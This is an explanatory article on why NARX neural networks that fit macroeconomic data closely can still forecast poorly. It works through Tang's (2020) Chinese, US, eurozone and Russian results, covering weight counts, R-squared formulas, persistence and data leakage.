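# Why a neural network can fit macroeconomic data closely yet forecast poorly: overfitting, misspecification and limited information

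## The NARX network and the forecasting task

A nonlinear autoregressive network with exogenous inputs, or NARX network, is a neural network that predicts a series from its own past values and the past values of other series. Economists have used such networks to forecast inflation, industrial output and investment. Some reproduce past data almost exactly but forecast badly. For example, the network in Tang (2020), *Application of Nonlinear Autoregressive with Exogenous Input (NARX) neural network*, fit Chinese consumer price inflation almost perfectly, but its forecasts were less accurate than the average of the financial institutions that predicted the same series.

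### The equation

The model fits on one line:

y(t) = F(y(t−1), y(t−2), ..., y(t−d); x(t−1), x(t−2), ..., x(t−d)) + ε(t)

Here t counts periods, usually months or quarters, and y(t) is the target, for example consumer price inflation in month t. The number d sets how many past values, or lags, enter the equation. Tang uses 12 lags for monthly series and 4 for quarterly ones, reasoning that a year of history is enough to capture a series' level and recent growth. The x terms are exogenous inputs, other series such as business surveys that the model takes as given and does not forecast. Each x(t) can represent one series or several.

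F is the function that turns these past values into a forecast, and in a NARX network it is a neural network. The last term, ε(t), is the error, the difference between y(t) and the forecast. If F is the best possible function of the inputs, its output is the signal, the part of the target that the inputs can predict, and ε(t) is the noise, the part they cannot predict.

The model came from control engineering. In 1985 Leontaritis and Billings described a wide class of nonlinear systems with an equation in lagged inputs, outputs and errors. Chen, Billings and Grant (1990), in *Non-linear system identification using neural networks*, dropped the lagged errors and used a neural network for F, since the true function of a real system is usually complicated and its form unknown. By 1997, when Siegelmann, Horne and Giles published *Computational Capabilities of Recurrent NARX Neural Networks*,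 engineers had fitted NARX networks to heat exchangers, waste water plants and a process in an oil refinery. The 1997 paper's version of the equation also includes the input at time t, x(t). An engineer who sets the current in a circuit knows this input in advance, but an economist in March does not yet have the April business survey.

### Inside the network

The standard network has one hidden layer and a linear output. Write z for the full list of lagged values that go in. Each hidden unit multiplies every value in z by its own weight, adds the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through the function tanh, which turns any number into one between −1 and 1. The output adds up the hidden units' results, each times a further weight, plus one more constant:

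h_j = tanh(b_j + w_j1 z_1 + w_j2 z_2 + ...)

forecast = c + v_1 h_1 + v_2 h_2 + ...

The network's nonlinearity comes from tanh, which is almost a straight line near zero and flat far from it. A rise in a price survey can therefore push the inflation forecast up strongly in one range and hardly at all in another.

The number of weights follows from the layout. Take two exogenous inputs, three lags and two hidden units. The target's own past counts as a series too, so three series with three lags each give 9 input values. A hidden unit needs 9 weights and a constant, which makes 10, or 20 for the pair. The output needs 2 weights and a constant. The total is 23. With m exogenous inputs, d lags and h hidden units, the rule is

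number of weights = h × [(m + 1) × d + 1] + h + 1

The number of weights in a network includes the constants. The lecture notes *Neural Networks for Time Series* show a program that counts this way, reporting 8 × 17 + 9 = 145 weights for a network with 16 input values and 8 hidden units. The number of input values grows with the number of series times the number of lags, so a network with few hidden units can still have many weights. With two hidden units and twelve monthly lags of the target and of each of ten exogenous inputs, a network needs 269 weights.

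Cybenko and Funahashi proved in 1989 that a single hidden layer with enough units can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, and Chen and colleagues based their argument for neural networks on that theorem. The theorem guarantees that a good set of weights exists, but not that anyone can find it from a short, noisy sample, and the network may need a great many units. Tang started with one hidden unit and added more until the error barely improved, usually stopping at two or three.

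### The linear model next door

If F is a weighted sum, the equation becomes a linear autoregression with exogenous inputs, which has been a standard economic forecasting model for decades. With the nine input values above, it would need 10 coefficients instead of 23 weights. A network without hidden layers is a linear regression, so *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2025) includes zero hidden layers as an option in its search and uses the data to select among the options.

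The smallest possible case shows what the hidden layer adds. Thielbar and Dickey (2011), in *Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, study a series with one lag, one hidden unit and no exogenous inputs:

y(t) = α₀ + α₁ y(t−1) + λ tanh(γ (y(t−1) − c)) + ε(t)

When λ is zero, this is a linear autoregression. Otherwise the line bends at c, with λ setting the size of the bend and γ its sharpness. Thielbar and Dickey generated series of 1,000 observations from this equation, so they knew the true parameters, and then tried to recover them. The estimation often failed to converge even when they started it from the true values, and some of the runs that did converge gave absurd estimates, close to 100 or −100. They also measured how much accuracy a linear autoregression would lose on the same data. When the bend ran in the same direction as the line (λ positive), it lost almost none. So even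 when a relation is nonlinear, a linear model can forecast it about as well as a nonlinear one, with far fewer parameters to estimate.

### Training, validation and test samples

To train a network is to search for the weights that minimise the mean squared error on a set of past observations. The mean squared error is the average of the squared gaps between outcome and forecast:

MSE = (1/n) × the sum over n periods of [y(t) − forecast(t)]²

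Squaring the errors makes one large error count more than several small ones with the same total. Training starts from random weights and improves them step by step, so different starting points can produce different networks. MathWorks' *Design Time Series NARX Feedback Neural Networks*, the manual for a widely used software package, therefore advises users to retrain several times.

During training the inputs are the true past values, so each fitted value is a forecast one period ahead. To forecast further ahead, the forecaster has to feed the network's own forecasts back in as inputs, and the errors can accumulate. MathWorks' *Create and Train NARX Network for Time Series Forecasting* predicts the position of a magnet hovering over an electromagnet. The typical error on the test data is 0.0046 standard deviations one step ahead and 0.9063 when the network runs on its own output. An accuracy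 figure therefore means little without the forecast horizon.

The forecaster also has to choose the number of lags, the number of hidden units and the strength of any penalty on the weights. Training error is a bad guide to these choices, because a larger network can nearly always reduce it. Forecasters therefore estimate the weights on a training sample, compare candidate designs on a validation sample, and set aside a test sample that they use for neither step. Chi and colleagues do this for US unemployment with monthly data that begin in 1960. They choose among designs using forecasts for 1980 to 1999, in a search of about 11,500 runs, then fix the design and evaluate it on the years from 2000 onwards. Each month they re-estimate the weights on all the data up to that date. They do not count the validation results as genuine forecasts, because the design that performs best out of thousands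 on a given period does so partly by luck.

Their split is chronological, whereas Tang assigns periods at random, with 70 per cent for training, 10 per cent for validation and 20 per cent for testing. A test month can then fall between two training months, which makes the task easier than real forecasting, where every training month lies in the past.

### Benchmarks and consensus forecasts

A mean squared error is hard to interpret without another to compare it with. It is usually compared with the error of a benchmark forecast, a simple rule that any serious model ought to beat. Two of the simplest benchmarks are to predict that the last value will repeat and to predict the historical mean. The table applies both to quarterly US growth in 2025, in per cent, calculated from FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product*, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's copy of the official figures. The historical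 mean is the average growth rate from 1947 to the end of 2024.

| Quarter of 2025 | Actual growth | Last value | Squared error | Historical mean | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.16 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Second | 0.95 | −0.16 | 1.23 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| Third | 1.08 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Fourth | 0.16 | 1.08 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Mean squared error | | | 0.62 | | 0.34 |

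The historical mean is more accurate here, but four quarters are far too few to establish which forecast is better, and a forecaster in 2025 would have had earlier, unrevised figures. Taking square roots puts the errors back into percentage points, 0.58 for the historical mean and 0.79 for the other forecast. The ratio of the smaller error to the larger is 0.74. Forecasting studies usually report a ratio of this kind, dividing the model's error by the benchmark's, so a value below 1 means the model is more accurate.

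A tougher benchmark is a linear autoregression on the last four quarters. In *LGB+*, Goulet Coulombe (2026) calls it the naive benchmark any forecaster must beat, and says it is familiar to see a large model with many predictors lose to it badly. He also tested an ordinary feed-forward neural network. For unemployment one quarter ahead, the ratio of the network's forecast error to the autoregression's was 0.94 over 2007 to 2019 and 1.41 from 2022 to early 2025. Across the five targets he forecast with that network, at three horizons each, it beat the autoregression in 8 of 15 cases before the pandemic and 5 of 15 after it.

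Chi and colleagues trace neural networks in economic and financial forecasting to work by White in 1988, and report that for years these networks brought only limited improvements over linear models. In their own 2025 results, shrinkage, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero, was essential, while nonlinearity added little. Neural networks have had some successes, but the gains tend to be small. *Deep-$\pi^*$* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Almosova and Andresen in which a recurrent network forecast US inflation slightly better than an autoregression and about as well as a linear model with seasonal terms.

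The other benchmark is the consensus forecast, the average forecast of professional economists or institutions. Tang takes his from WIND, a Chinese financial database that averages the predictions of major financial institutions in China and abroad. Goulet Coulombe uses the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose ratio for unemployment four quarters ahead was 0.49 after the pandemic, against 0.82 for the neural network. He attributes the survey's advantage in such periods to judgment and up-to-the-minute information, which a statistical model's inputs don't include. But the survey can also forecast poorly, and its ratio for inflation one quarter ahead rose from 0.86 before the pandemic to 1.59 after it.

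### How little data there is

The magnet data contain 4,001 readings taken a hundredth of a second apart, which is forty seconds of recording. FRED's series for US real GDP has 316 observations from the first quarter of 1947 to the last quarter of 2025. An engineer can collect more magnet data by running the machine for another minute, but the GDP series gains only one observation every three months.

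Splitting the data leaves even smaller samples. Goulet Coulombe puts a typical macroeconomic training sample at about 250 observations. His test period before the pandemic has 51 quarters, and his test period after it has 13 for GDP and unemployment. Monthly series are longer, with 768 months in Chi and colleagues' data, but neighbouring months resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent observations would. Survey series are often the shortest. A model can normally use only the periods in which every input exists, so one survey that began recently can shorten the whole sample. Tang's data for Chinese consumer prices cover only 58 months.

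The networks used for forecasting are still large. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) trains one with three hidden layers of 400 units on a US database of about 128 monthly series. With a single value of each series as input, such a network has 372,801 weights. This count overstates how flexibly the network can fit its sample, because shrinkage and early stopping constrain the weights, but it does show how much constraint the network needs.

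### Three explanations

A network can fit the data closely and forecast poorly for several reasons, and more than one may apply at once. Overfitting is fitting the noise of the estimation sample, which lowers the error on that sample and raises the error of forecasts. Misspecification is using a model family that does not contain the true relation, because of its form, its variables or its assumption that the relation stays constant. Information poverty means that even the best possible use of the available inputs leaves most of the target's variation unpredicted. In the NARX equation, overfitting is a fault in the estimated weights, misspecification is a fault in the choice of F or of the x series, and information poverty is a large ε(t) that no choice of F can reduce.

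## A published case: Chinese inflation fitted almost exactly and forecast badly

In a study released in May 2020, Tang trained NARX networks to forecast 13 Chinese indicators, nine American ones and nine for the eurozone, and more networks to reproduce 14 official targets of the Russian government and central bank. He concluded that governments should use well-trained networks to assist or even replace human judgment in forecasting. His Chinese results support that advice least. The consensus of financial institutions forecast nine of the 13 indicators better than the network did, and for most of those nine the network had fitted past data closely.

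### The design

The exogenous inputs are mostly business and household surveys. The network for consumer price inflation has 15 of them. Two are versions of a price index from the investment bank CICC, and four are purchasing managers' indices of selling prices, which come from monthly surveys of whether firms' prices rose or fell. Three measure consumer confidence. Three series on expected prices come from a household survey by China's central bank, and the last three, on inflation, monetary conditions and monetary policy, come from the investment firm Nine Martingale. The household survey is quarterly, so Tang converted it to monthly values, which gives that input only one new reading every three months.

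He preferred inputs with a similar statistical meaning to the target, then those with a linear relation to it, then those with a strong linear correlation. Series with arbitrary nonlinear relations to the target ranked near the bottom. The networks therefore received mainly inputs that an ordinary linear regression could also have used. He converted the series to year-on-year growth where he could, and rescaled them to run from −1 to 1.

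Each network uses a year of lags and usually has two hidden units. Tang describes the best configuration as the one with the lowest training error, which does little to prevent choosing too large a network.

He trained all the networks with Bayesian regularisation, a form of shrinkage. MathWorks' *Shallow Neural Network Time-Series Prediction and Modeling*, a guide to the software he used, recommends it for noisy or small problems. He also followed the software's practice of splitting the data randomly into training, validation and test samples. This can cause leakage, in which information about the test months reaches the model.

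The validation months probably did little. According to the MathWorks manual page for *trainbr*, the Bayesian routine, validation does not stop training unless the user switches that option on. Tang's charts mark only training and test points, so he may have left it off, in which case only the penalty limited the weights.

### Results for China

For each indicator, Tang plotted the network's output, the actual figure and the WIND consensus, and compared the errors of the network and the consensus. He describes the gaps in words and does not give the two mean squared errors side by side, so it is unclear by how many percentage points the network did worse. Nine of the indicators fall into three groups.

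| Group | Indicator | Fit in the training periods | Forecasts in the test periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close fit, poor forecast | Consumer prices | Errors almost zero | Most errors much larger than the consensus's |
| Close fit, poor forecast | Fixed investment | Errors almost zero | All errors much larger than the consensus's |
| Close fit, poor forecast | Retail sales | Errors almost zero | Much like fixed investment |
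| Close fit, poor forecast | Industrial output | Closer than the consensus in most months | Further off than the consensus in most months |
| Poor fit, poor forecast | GDP | Worse than the consensus on average | Most errors much larger than the consensus's |
| Poor fit, poor forecast | M2 (a broad measure of money) | At best slightly better than the consensus | Further off than the consensus in most months |
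| Close fit, good forecast | Producer prices | Errors almost zero | Closer than the consensus in most months |
| Close fit, good forecast | Exports | No worse than the consensus | At least as good as the consensus |
| Close fit, good forecast | Exchange rate (yuan per dollar) | Errors almost zero | Closer than the consensus in most months |

The errors for industrial output and exports were far from zero. These two fits count as close only because the network did at least as well as the consensus on the training months.

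The other four indicators are imports, bank loans, the one-year deposit rate and the short-term loan rate. The imports network fitted about as well as the consensus but forecast worse. The other three networks fitted almost exactly. The bank loans network forecast as accurately as the consensus in about half of its test months, but the two interest rate networks did so in only a very small share of theirs. Tang nevertheless counts both interest rates among the targets that a network can forecast well from a few relevant inputs.

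The GDP comparison rests on fewer quarters than it seems to. The GDP data begin in 1992, but WIND's consensus forecasts begin only in 2010, so they cover 40 of the 107 quarters that the network could predict. With a fifth of the quarters drawn at random for testing, about eight test quarters would have a consensus forecast to compare.

### Counting the weights

Tang does not report the number of weights in his networks, but it can be calculated from his lists of inputs and the rule in the previous section. The consumer price data run from May 2015 to February 2020, which is 58 months. The first 12 serve only as lags, leaving 46 months to predict. A 70/10/20 split gives about 32 months for training, five for validation and nine for testing. With 12 lags each, the 15 inputs and inflation itself make 192 input values. Two hidden units then need 2 × 193 = 386 weights, and the output needs three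 more. The total is 389, or about 12 weights for every training month.

The next table shows the same calculation for all 13 networks, ordered from the most weights per training period to the fewest. It assumes two hidden units in each network, and a third would increase the number of weights by roughly half. The counts of input series are approximate where the published lists repeat some names or run them together.

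| Indicator | Input series | Weights | Training periods | Test periods | Weights per training period | Forecast against the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producer prices | 38 | 941 | 32 | 9 | 29 | Better |
| Exchange rate | 28 | 701 | 36 | 10 | 19 | Better |
| Exports | 34 | 845 | 52 | 15 | 16 | At least as good |
| Consumer prices | 15 | 389 | 32 | 9 | 12 | Worse |
| Fixed investment | 27 | 677 | 59 | 17 | 11 | Worse |
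| One-year deposit rate | 41 | 1,013 | 127 | 36 | 8 | Worse |
| Bank loans | 25 | 629 | 85 | 24 | 7 | About equal |
| Short-term loan rate | 37 | 917 | 127 | 36 | 7 | Worse |
| Retail sales | 15 | 389 | 85 | 24 | 5 | Worse |
| Industrial output | 13 | 341 | 119 | 34 | 3 | Worse |
| Imports | 5 | 149 | 52 | 15 | 3 | Worse |
| GDP (quarterly) | 17 | 149 | 75 | 21 | 2 | Worse |
| M2 | 4 | 125 | 163 | 47 | 0.8 | Worse |

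The closeness of the fit roughly follows this order. Every network with five or more weights per training period, except the one for exports, had training errors near zero. None of the four networks with fewer weights per period did. This is expected, because a network with many weights per observation can follow its sample closely.

Surprisingly, the three networks that forecast best relative to the consensus have the most weights per training period. The producer price network has 941 weights, more than the consumer price network, and both were trained on 58 months of data. Yet the producer price network forecast better than the consensus and the consumer price network forecast worse. If a high raw count of weights were enough to spoil a forecast, the producer price network should have been the worst of the 13, and the M2 network, the only one with fewer weights than training periods, should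 have been among the best.

I wouldn't read much more than that into the ranking. Shrinkage makes these networks less flexible than their raw parameter counts suggest, by an amount Tang does not report. The test samples are also tiny, with about nine months each for producer and consumer prices. If two forecasts are equally good, each has a 50% chance of being closer in at least five of nine months, so a bare majority is almost no evidence. Tang's statement that the consumer price errors were much larger than the consensus's is stronger evidence, though he gives no figure.

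### Tang's explanation

Tang explains each bad forecast in nearly the same way, saying that the chosen indicators give only "limited and partial" information about the target. He attributes the good forecasts to "abundant and comprehensive" inputs, and his remedy for the bad ones is to add more series.

Tang's best evidence is a pair of networks, one predicting year-on-year growth in China's exports and the other in its imports. The samples are almost the same, with 75 months to predict for exports and 74 for imports, but the inputs are very different. The exports network had 34 series, including surveys of orders and costs that the customs service collects from exporters. The imports network had only four purchasing managers' indices and a shipping index. In training, both networks fitted about as well as the consensus. In the test months, the exports network was at least as accurate as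 the consensus, while the imports network was less accurate.

Tang's claim that this proves the inputs were the cause is too strong, because the target and the consensus forecast used for comparison changed along with the inputs. Imports may be harder to predict than exports whatever the inputs, or the institutions may forecast imports better. Separating these possibilities would require forecasting imports twice, once with the five series and once with many more.

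The exports network has 845 weights and the imports network 149, yet the exports network forecast better on a sample of the same length. This counts against the explanation that a network forecasts badly because it has too many weights for its sample. But Tang's design cannot separate the effect of more information from the effect of a larger network, because every series he adds also brings 24 more weights (12 lags for each of two hidden units).

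MathWorks suggests a different diagnosis in its software guide. It advises that good performance on the training set and poor performance on the test set "could indicate the model is overfitting", and recommends fewer hidden units. It also lists Tang's recommendation, more input values, as a remedy if more relevant information is available. Fewer hidden units would make the consumer price network smaller, whereas more inputs would make it larger.

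Tang warns that too many hidden units can produce a false fit that does not carry over to new data, but he treats his own networks as simple because they have only two or three. He does not discuss the number of inputs and lags as a source of weights, although they account for nearly all the weights in his networks. To support choosing closely related inputs, he cites earlier studies in which inputs with a stronger relation to the target gave more accurate forecasts, provided that the network had not overfitted. The question for consumer prices is whether his network met that condition.

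### The same target with more inputs

The eurozone study comes closer to the missing experiment, because Tang forecast the same nine indicators twice and changed only the inputs. The smaller input set has about 54 series for the eurozone as a whole, such as business confidence and the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. The larger set adds roughly 500 series for the 19 member countries. The larger set gave a closer fit and better forecasts for all nine indicators.

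This is better evidence for his explanation than the exports and imports pair, because the target cannot account for the difference. But the result is hard to reconcile with the size of the networks. With two hidden units and twelve lags, the larger set needs roughly 13,000 weights, and only about 118 of the 168 months in the sample are used for training. That is more than 100 weights per training month, nine times the ratio for Chinese consumer prices, yet Tang reports forecasts at least as accurate as the International Monetary Fund's. Either the penalty restrained the weights very effectively and the country series contained a lot of extra information, or the random test months were much easier to predict than real future months.

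In the Russian study the fit stayed about the same while the forecasts changed. Tang tried to reproduce 14 official goals, such as the government's targets for growth and unemployment, first from one to four closely related series and then from a set covering the whole economy. Most of the networks trained on the small sets already fitted the training months almost exactly, but he reports that those trained on the large set forecast far better for all 14 goals. (One sentence in his paper swaps the two sets of errors, presumably by mistake, since he draws the same conclusion from it.) So a close fit to the training months was a poor guide to which network would forecast well.

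The Russian targets are a poor test of forecasting, however, because Tang converted them from annual figures to monthly ones. The official growth target covers 2016 to 2020, so its 60 monthly values come from only five annual numbers. Because months were assigned to the samples at random, nearly every test month has training months from the same year, and a network can do well by identifying the year. A large set of inputs would help it do that even if they contained nothing useful about the following year.

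### What the networks had to beat

The consensus forecast of Chinese inflation may have drawn on later information than Tang's networks did. The networks predict each month from data up to the month before, so a forecast for November uses nothing later than October. Professional forecasters usually give their forecasts after that point. Caixin's *China Inflation Seen Picking Up as Bad Weather Lifts Food Prices* (2025), published on 9 December, reports 13 institutions' forecasts for November, which had already ended. On average they expected inflation of 0.7 per cent, up from 0.2 per cent in October, because bad weather had made vegetables more expensive. None of the 15 inputs in Tang's consumer price network measures food prices, and even a food price series that stopped in October would have missed that rise.

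*Global Financial Spillovers of Chinese Macroeconomic Surprises* (Gutierrez, Turen and Vicondoa, 2025) uses a similar Bloomberg survey that covers most of the same Chinese indicators. The survey's last forecasts are made, on average, one to two days before the official release, and forecasters can revise them until minutes before. Tang does not say when WIND collects its forecasts. If WIND collects them equally late, part of the consensus forecast's advantage over the network comes from a few more weeks of news, and even a perfect network with his inputs might have been less accurate.

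The exchange rate result complicates this. The target is the average rate over the month, which anyone can calculate almost exactly from daily quotes by the last days of that month. A consensus collected that late would be very hard to beat, yet Tang's network was closer in most test months. Perhaps WIND collects its exchange rate forecasts earlier than its other forecasts, or perhaps the random choice of test months gave the network an advantage.

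Tang's networks for the United States compare well with the forecasts in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. They all used the same large set of inputs, including two indices for each state. They were closer than the IMF in most test months for exports and imports, at least as close for six other indicators, and further off only for government revenue, which jumps sharply. But the IMF forecasts are annual, while the targets are monthly. Only unemployment and consumer prices were originally monthly, and Tang converted the other seven targets from quarterly series.

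An annual forecast cannot follow movements within the year, so it can be less accurate than a very crude rule even when it gets the year's average exactly right. Suppose growth is 0 per cent in the last quarter of one year and then 1, 2, 3 and 4 per cent in the four quarters of the next. A perfect annual forecast is the average, 2.5 per cent, and its errors are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 points, for a mean squared error of 1.25. Repeating the previous quarter's figure misses by one point every time, for a mean squared error of only 1, because this rule uses a new figure every quarter.

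Tang concedes part of this, writing that monthly swings in exports and imports keep the actual figures far from the IMF's annual ones, which makes those two series the easiest on which for a network to beat the IMF's forecasts. He still attributes the American results to the large set of inputs, citing a comparison of the networks for US and Chinese GDP that uses an unusual formula for R-squared. Those networks differ in country, period, frequency and number of inputs, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the inputs. The mismatch with the IMF's forecasts also affects the eurozone results, but not the comparison there between the smaller and larger sets of inputs.

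## What a close fit does and does not show

A forecaster should check that a gap between fit and forecast is real before looking for its cause. A model can score well because of how the score is calculated, because the target barely moves from month to month, or because the test was easier than real forecasting. All three affect how to interpret Tang's results.

### R-squared with and without the mean

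R-squared measures how much of a series' variation a model explains. The standard version, centred R-squared, compares the model's errors with those of a constant forecast equal to the series' mean:

centred R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of y from its mean)

A perfect model scores 1, a model no better than the mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Tang divides by something else, the sum of the squared forecasts:

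Tang's R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared forecasts)

This version is uncentred, meaning that it doesn't subtract the mean, so a series that stays far from zero gets a high score whatever the model has learned. Suppose a growth rate has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, and the model forecasts 6 in every period. The mean squared error is 1 and the mean squared forecast is 36, so Tang's formula gives 1 − 1/36, or about 0.97, whereas centred R-squared gives 0.

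A forecast of 8 in every period is much worse, with a mean squared error of 5 (4 from being two points too high and 1 from the variation). Its centred R-squared is −4, but it scores 0.92 on Tang's formula. A forecast of 4 in every period has the same mean squared error but scores 0.69, because lower forecasts make the denominator smaller.

The formula also makes scores hard to compare across countries. A constant forecast at the mean scores 0.95 when growth averages 9 per cent with a standard deviation of 2, but 0.36 when growth averages 2.5 per cent with the same standard deviation. Tang's comparison of the networks for US and Chinese GDP therefore depends partly on how fast each economy grew. His comparisons with the consensus avoid this problem because they use the errors themselves.

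### Persistence

Centred R-squared can also be high for a model that has learned very little, if the series moves slowly. The simplest slow-moving series is a first-order autoregression, in which each value is a fixed fraction of the last one plus a random shock. Measure y as a deviation from its mean and let the fraction be 0.95:

y(t+1) = 0.95 × y(t) + shock

Applying the equation h times gives 0.95^h × y(t) plus future shocks. The best possible forecast is therefore 0.95^h × y(t), which explains a share 0.95^(2h) of the variance. The table compares this forecast with repeating the last value.

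| Months ahead | Share explained by the best forecast | Share explained by the last value | Best forecast's mean squared error divided by the last value's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

The best forecast here uses the exact equation, so it has no overfitting or misspecification, but the share of variance it explains still falls from 0.90 one month ahead to 0.29 a year ahead. A model that fits well one month ahead and forecasts poorly a year ahead may therefore have nothing wrong with it. A high score can also mean little. In the first row, the best possible model explains 90 per cent of the variance one month ahead, but its mean squared error is only 2.5 per cent lower than that of a forecast that repeats last month's figure.

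US data show a similar decline. In *Measuring Predictability*, Diebold and Kilian (2001) measured how predictable a series is by comparing the squared error of a short-range forecast with that of a forecast ten years ahead. Using autoregressions on quarterly data, they estimated that private investment is almost 80 per cent predictable one quarter ahead, 20 per cent a year ahead and essentially unpredictable beyond two years. Among its components, changes in inventories are close to unpredictable after one year, while investment in structures is still more than 20 per cent predictable after five.

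Many of Tang's targets have extra persistence because they are year-on-year rates. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Inflation persistence in the UK 1993-2019*, point out that annual inflation is the sum of the last twelve monthly figures, apart from a small compounding effect, and that the monthly figures are close to random noise once seasonal patterns are removed. If they were pure noise, next month's annual rate would still contain eleven monthly figures that are already public, so a forecaster could explain 11/12 of its variance, or 0.92, without being able to predict monthly inflation at all. Six months ahead the share would be 0.50, and twelve months ahead it would be zero. In the UK data a little persistence remains, because a shock to monthly inflation partly recurs a year later. About 34 per cent of the shock is still in the annual rate in the second year and about 10 per cent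 in the third.

Year-on-year rates also lag. The monthly changes in an annual rate are zero to eleven months old, or five and a half months on average. A 2012 US Census Bureau paper derives this lag for economic indicators in general. A model can therefore follow the annual rate closely even when monthly inflation has already turned. In *The problem of annual inflation rate indicator*, Arlt (2023) argues that models estimated on annual rates have biased parameters and give incorrect short-term forecasts.

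The same arithmetic limits how closely a model can fit without overfitting. If monthly inflation is noise, one twelfth of the variance of the annual rate is new each month, and no model can predict it from last month's data. The typical error should then be about 0.29 standard deviations (the square root of 1/12). Tang's consumer price network had training errors close to zero. Either its inputs predicted the coming month's price change almost perfectly, in which case the test errors should have been tiny too, or the network had matched changes that its inputs could not predict. Chinese prices may be more predictable than British ones, but persistence alone would not explain a nearly perfect fit.

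### One step ahead and many steps ahead

A network runs in open loop when it forecasts from actual past values, and in closed loop when it forecasts from its own earlier output. MathWorks trains, validates and tests a NARX network in open loop, so the R values its software displays describe forecasts one step ahead. MathWorks calls closed loop "a more stringent test".

Suppose inflation is 2 percentage points above its mean and, with no shocks, the gap each period is 0.95 times the gap in the previous period. A model that has learned a coefficient of 1 instead of 0.95 always predicts the last value it receives.

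| Month | Actual | Open-loop forecast | Error | Closed-loop forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1.81 | 1.90 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 1.47 | 1.55 | 0.08 | 2.00 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 1.08 | 1.14 | 0.06 | 2.00 | 0.92 |

In open loop the model receives the actual figure every month, and its errors shrink. In closed loop it relies on its own forecasts, and by month 12 its error is about sixteen times the open-loop error. If the model had learned 1.02, its closed-loop forecast would have risen to 2.54, an error of 1.46. A mistake in the coefficient that barely affects a forecast one month ahead can make a forecast for next year badly wrong.

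Closed-loop forecasts can work well. In MathWorks' manual, a network with ten hidden units follows the hovering magnet accurately for 900 steps on its own output, though as the first section showed, another network trained on the same kind of data does far worse. MathWorks stresses that the one-step errors have to be very small for this to work. The network also needs the future voltages. In MathWorks' *Multistep Neural Network Prediction*, a user with 20 steps of data who wants to forecast the next 20 must supply the voltage for each of them, just as an economist forecasting next year from business surveys would need next year's surveys.

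Economists can forecast the surveys as well, which adds errors, or fit a separate model for each horizon. Chi and colleagues fit separate models, matching each month's data directly with the outcome twelve months later. No forecast feeds into another, so errors cannot compound, but accuracy still falls because the series is harder to predict further ahead.

Tang's networks for China forecast one month ahead (one quarter for GDP) from actual past values, as they did in training, so neither a longer horizon nor compounding forecast errors can explain their poor results.

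### Leakage

When information from the test period leaks into the model, it usually lowers the test error and makes the model look more accurate than it would be in real use.

Tang split his months at random, although his software can also split them into contiguous blocks, according to MathWorks' *Divide Data for Optimal Neural Network Training*. With 70 per cent of months in the training sample, about nine in ten test months have a training month directly before or after them. The network also uses each month's actual figure as an input for the following twelve months, so the actual figure for a typical test month appears in about eight training examples.

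This matters more for year-on-year rates, because the rates for neighbouring months share 11 of their 12 monthly changes. Suppose again that the monthly changes are pure noise, each with a variance of 1. Using last month's annual rate as the estimate for this month gives a mean squared error of 2, because it leaves out the newest change and includes one that has dropped out. Averaging the rates for the month before and the month after halves the error to 1. A network does not receive the following month's rate as an input, but it may have trained on it, and a network with many weights can memorise its training data.

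Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, measured the effect of leakage on 1,462 days of temperature data. They trained an LSTM, a recurrent network designed to retain information over many steps, and built its training examples either before or after splitting the data. Building them first causes leakage because examples can straddle the boundary between training and test periods. In ten-fold cross-validation, which tests on each tenth of the data after training on the rest, this reduced the measured error by up to 20.5 per cent, from 2.89 to 2.30 degrees. With a single split the reduction was typically below 5 per cent, presumably because there are fewer boundaries.

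Another comparison in the temperature study is closer to Tang's design. With the same 70/10/20 proportions and the same length of training, a random split gave an average error of 1.64 degrees and a chronological split 1.82. Part of that gap may exist because the last days of the record were harder to predict. But a random split of a few dozen overlapping annual rates has far more boundaries per observation than any split in the temperature study, so the effect on Tang's results could well be larger.

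Random splits can be justified for some autoregressions, but less easily for models of annual rates. In those autoregressions, all the dependence between periods runs through the lagged values, which the model already has as inputs, so a randomly chosen test month is as new to the model as a future one. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) acknowledges such results for ordinary cross-validation. Annual rates do not meet this condition well, because twelve past annual rates do not determine the individual monthly changes, and the forecast errors stay correlated. A random split also lets the network train on months from both sides of any change in the economy, which a real forecaster cannot do.

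Converting quarterly data to monthly data is another source of leakage. If the conversion draws a straight line between quarterly figures, growth of 2.0 per cent in one quarter and 2.6 per cent in the next becomes monthly values of 2.0, 2.2, 2.4 and 2.6. Nobody could have known the 2.2 until the second quarter's figure came out. Once the network has it, it can predict the next two values by extending the line, so it can get two monthly values in every three right without any knowledge of the economy. Repeating each quarterly figure for three months has much the same effect. The problem affects seven of Tang's nine American targets and one of the surveys behind the consumer price network.

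Rescaling can also leak information from the test period into the training data. *bioLeak* (2026) warns about any data preparation that uses future observations. If Tang rescaled his series using the minimum and maximum of the whole sample, the training data contained some information about how extreme the test months would be.

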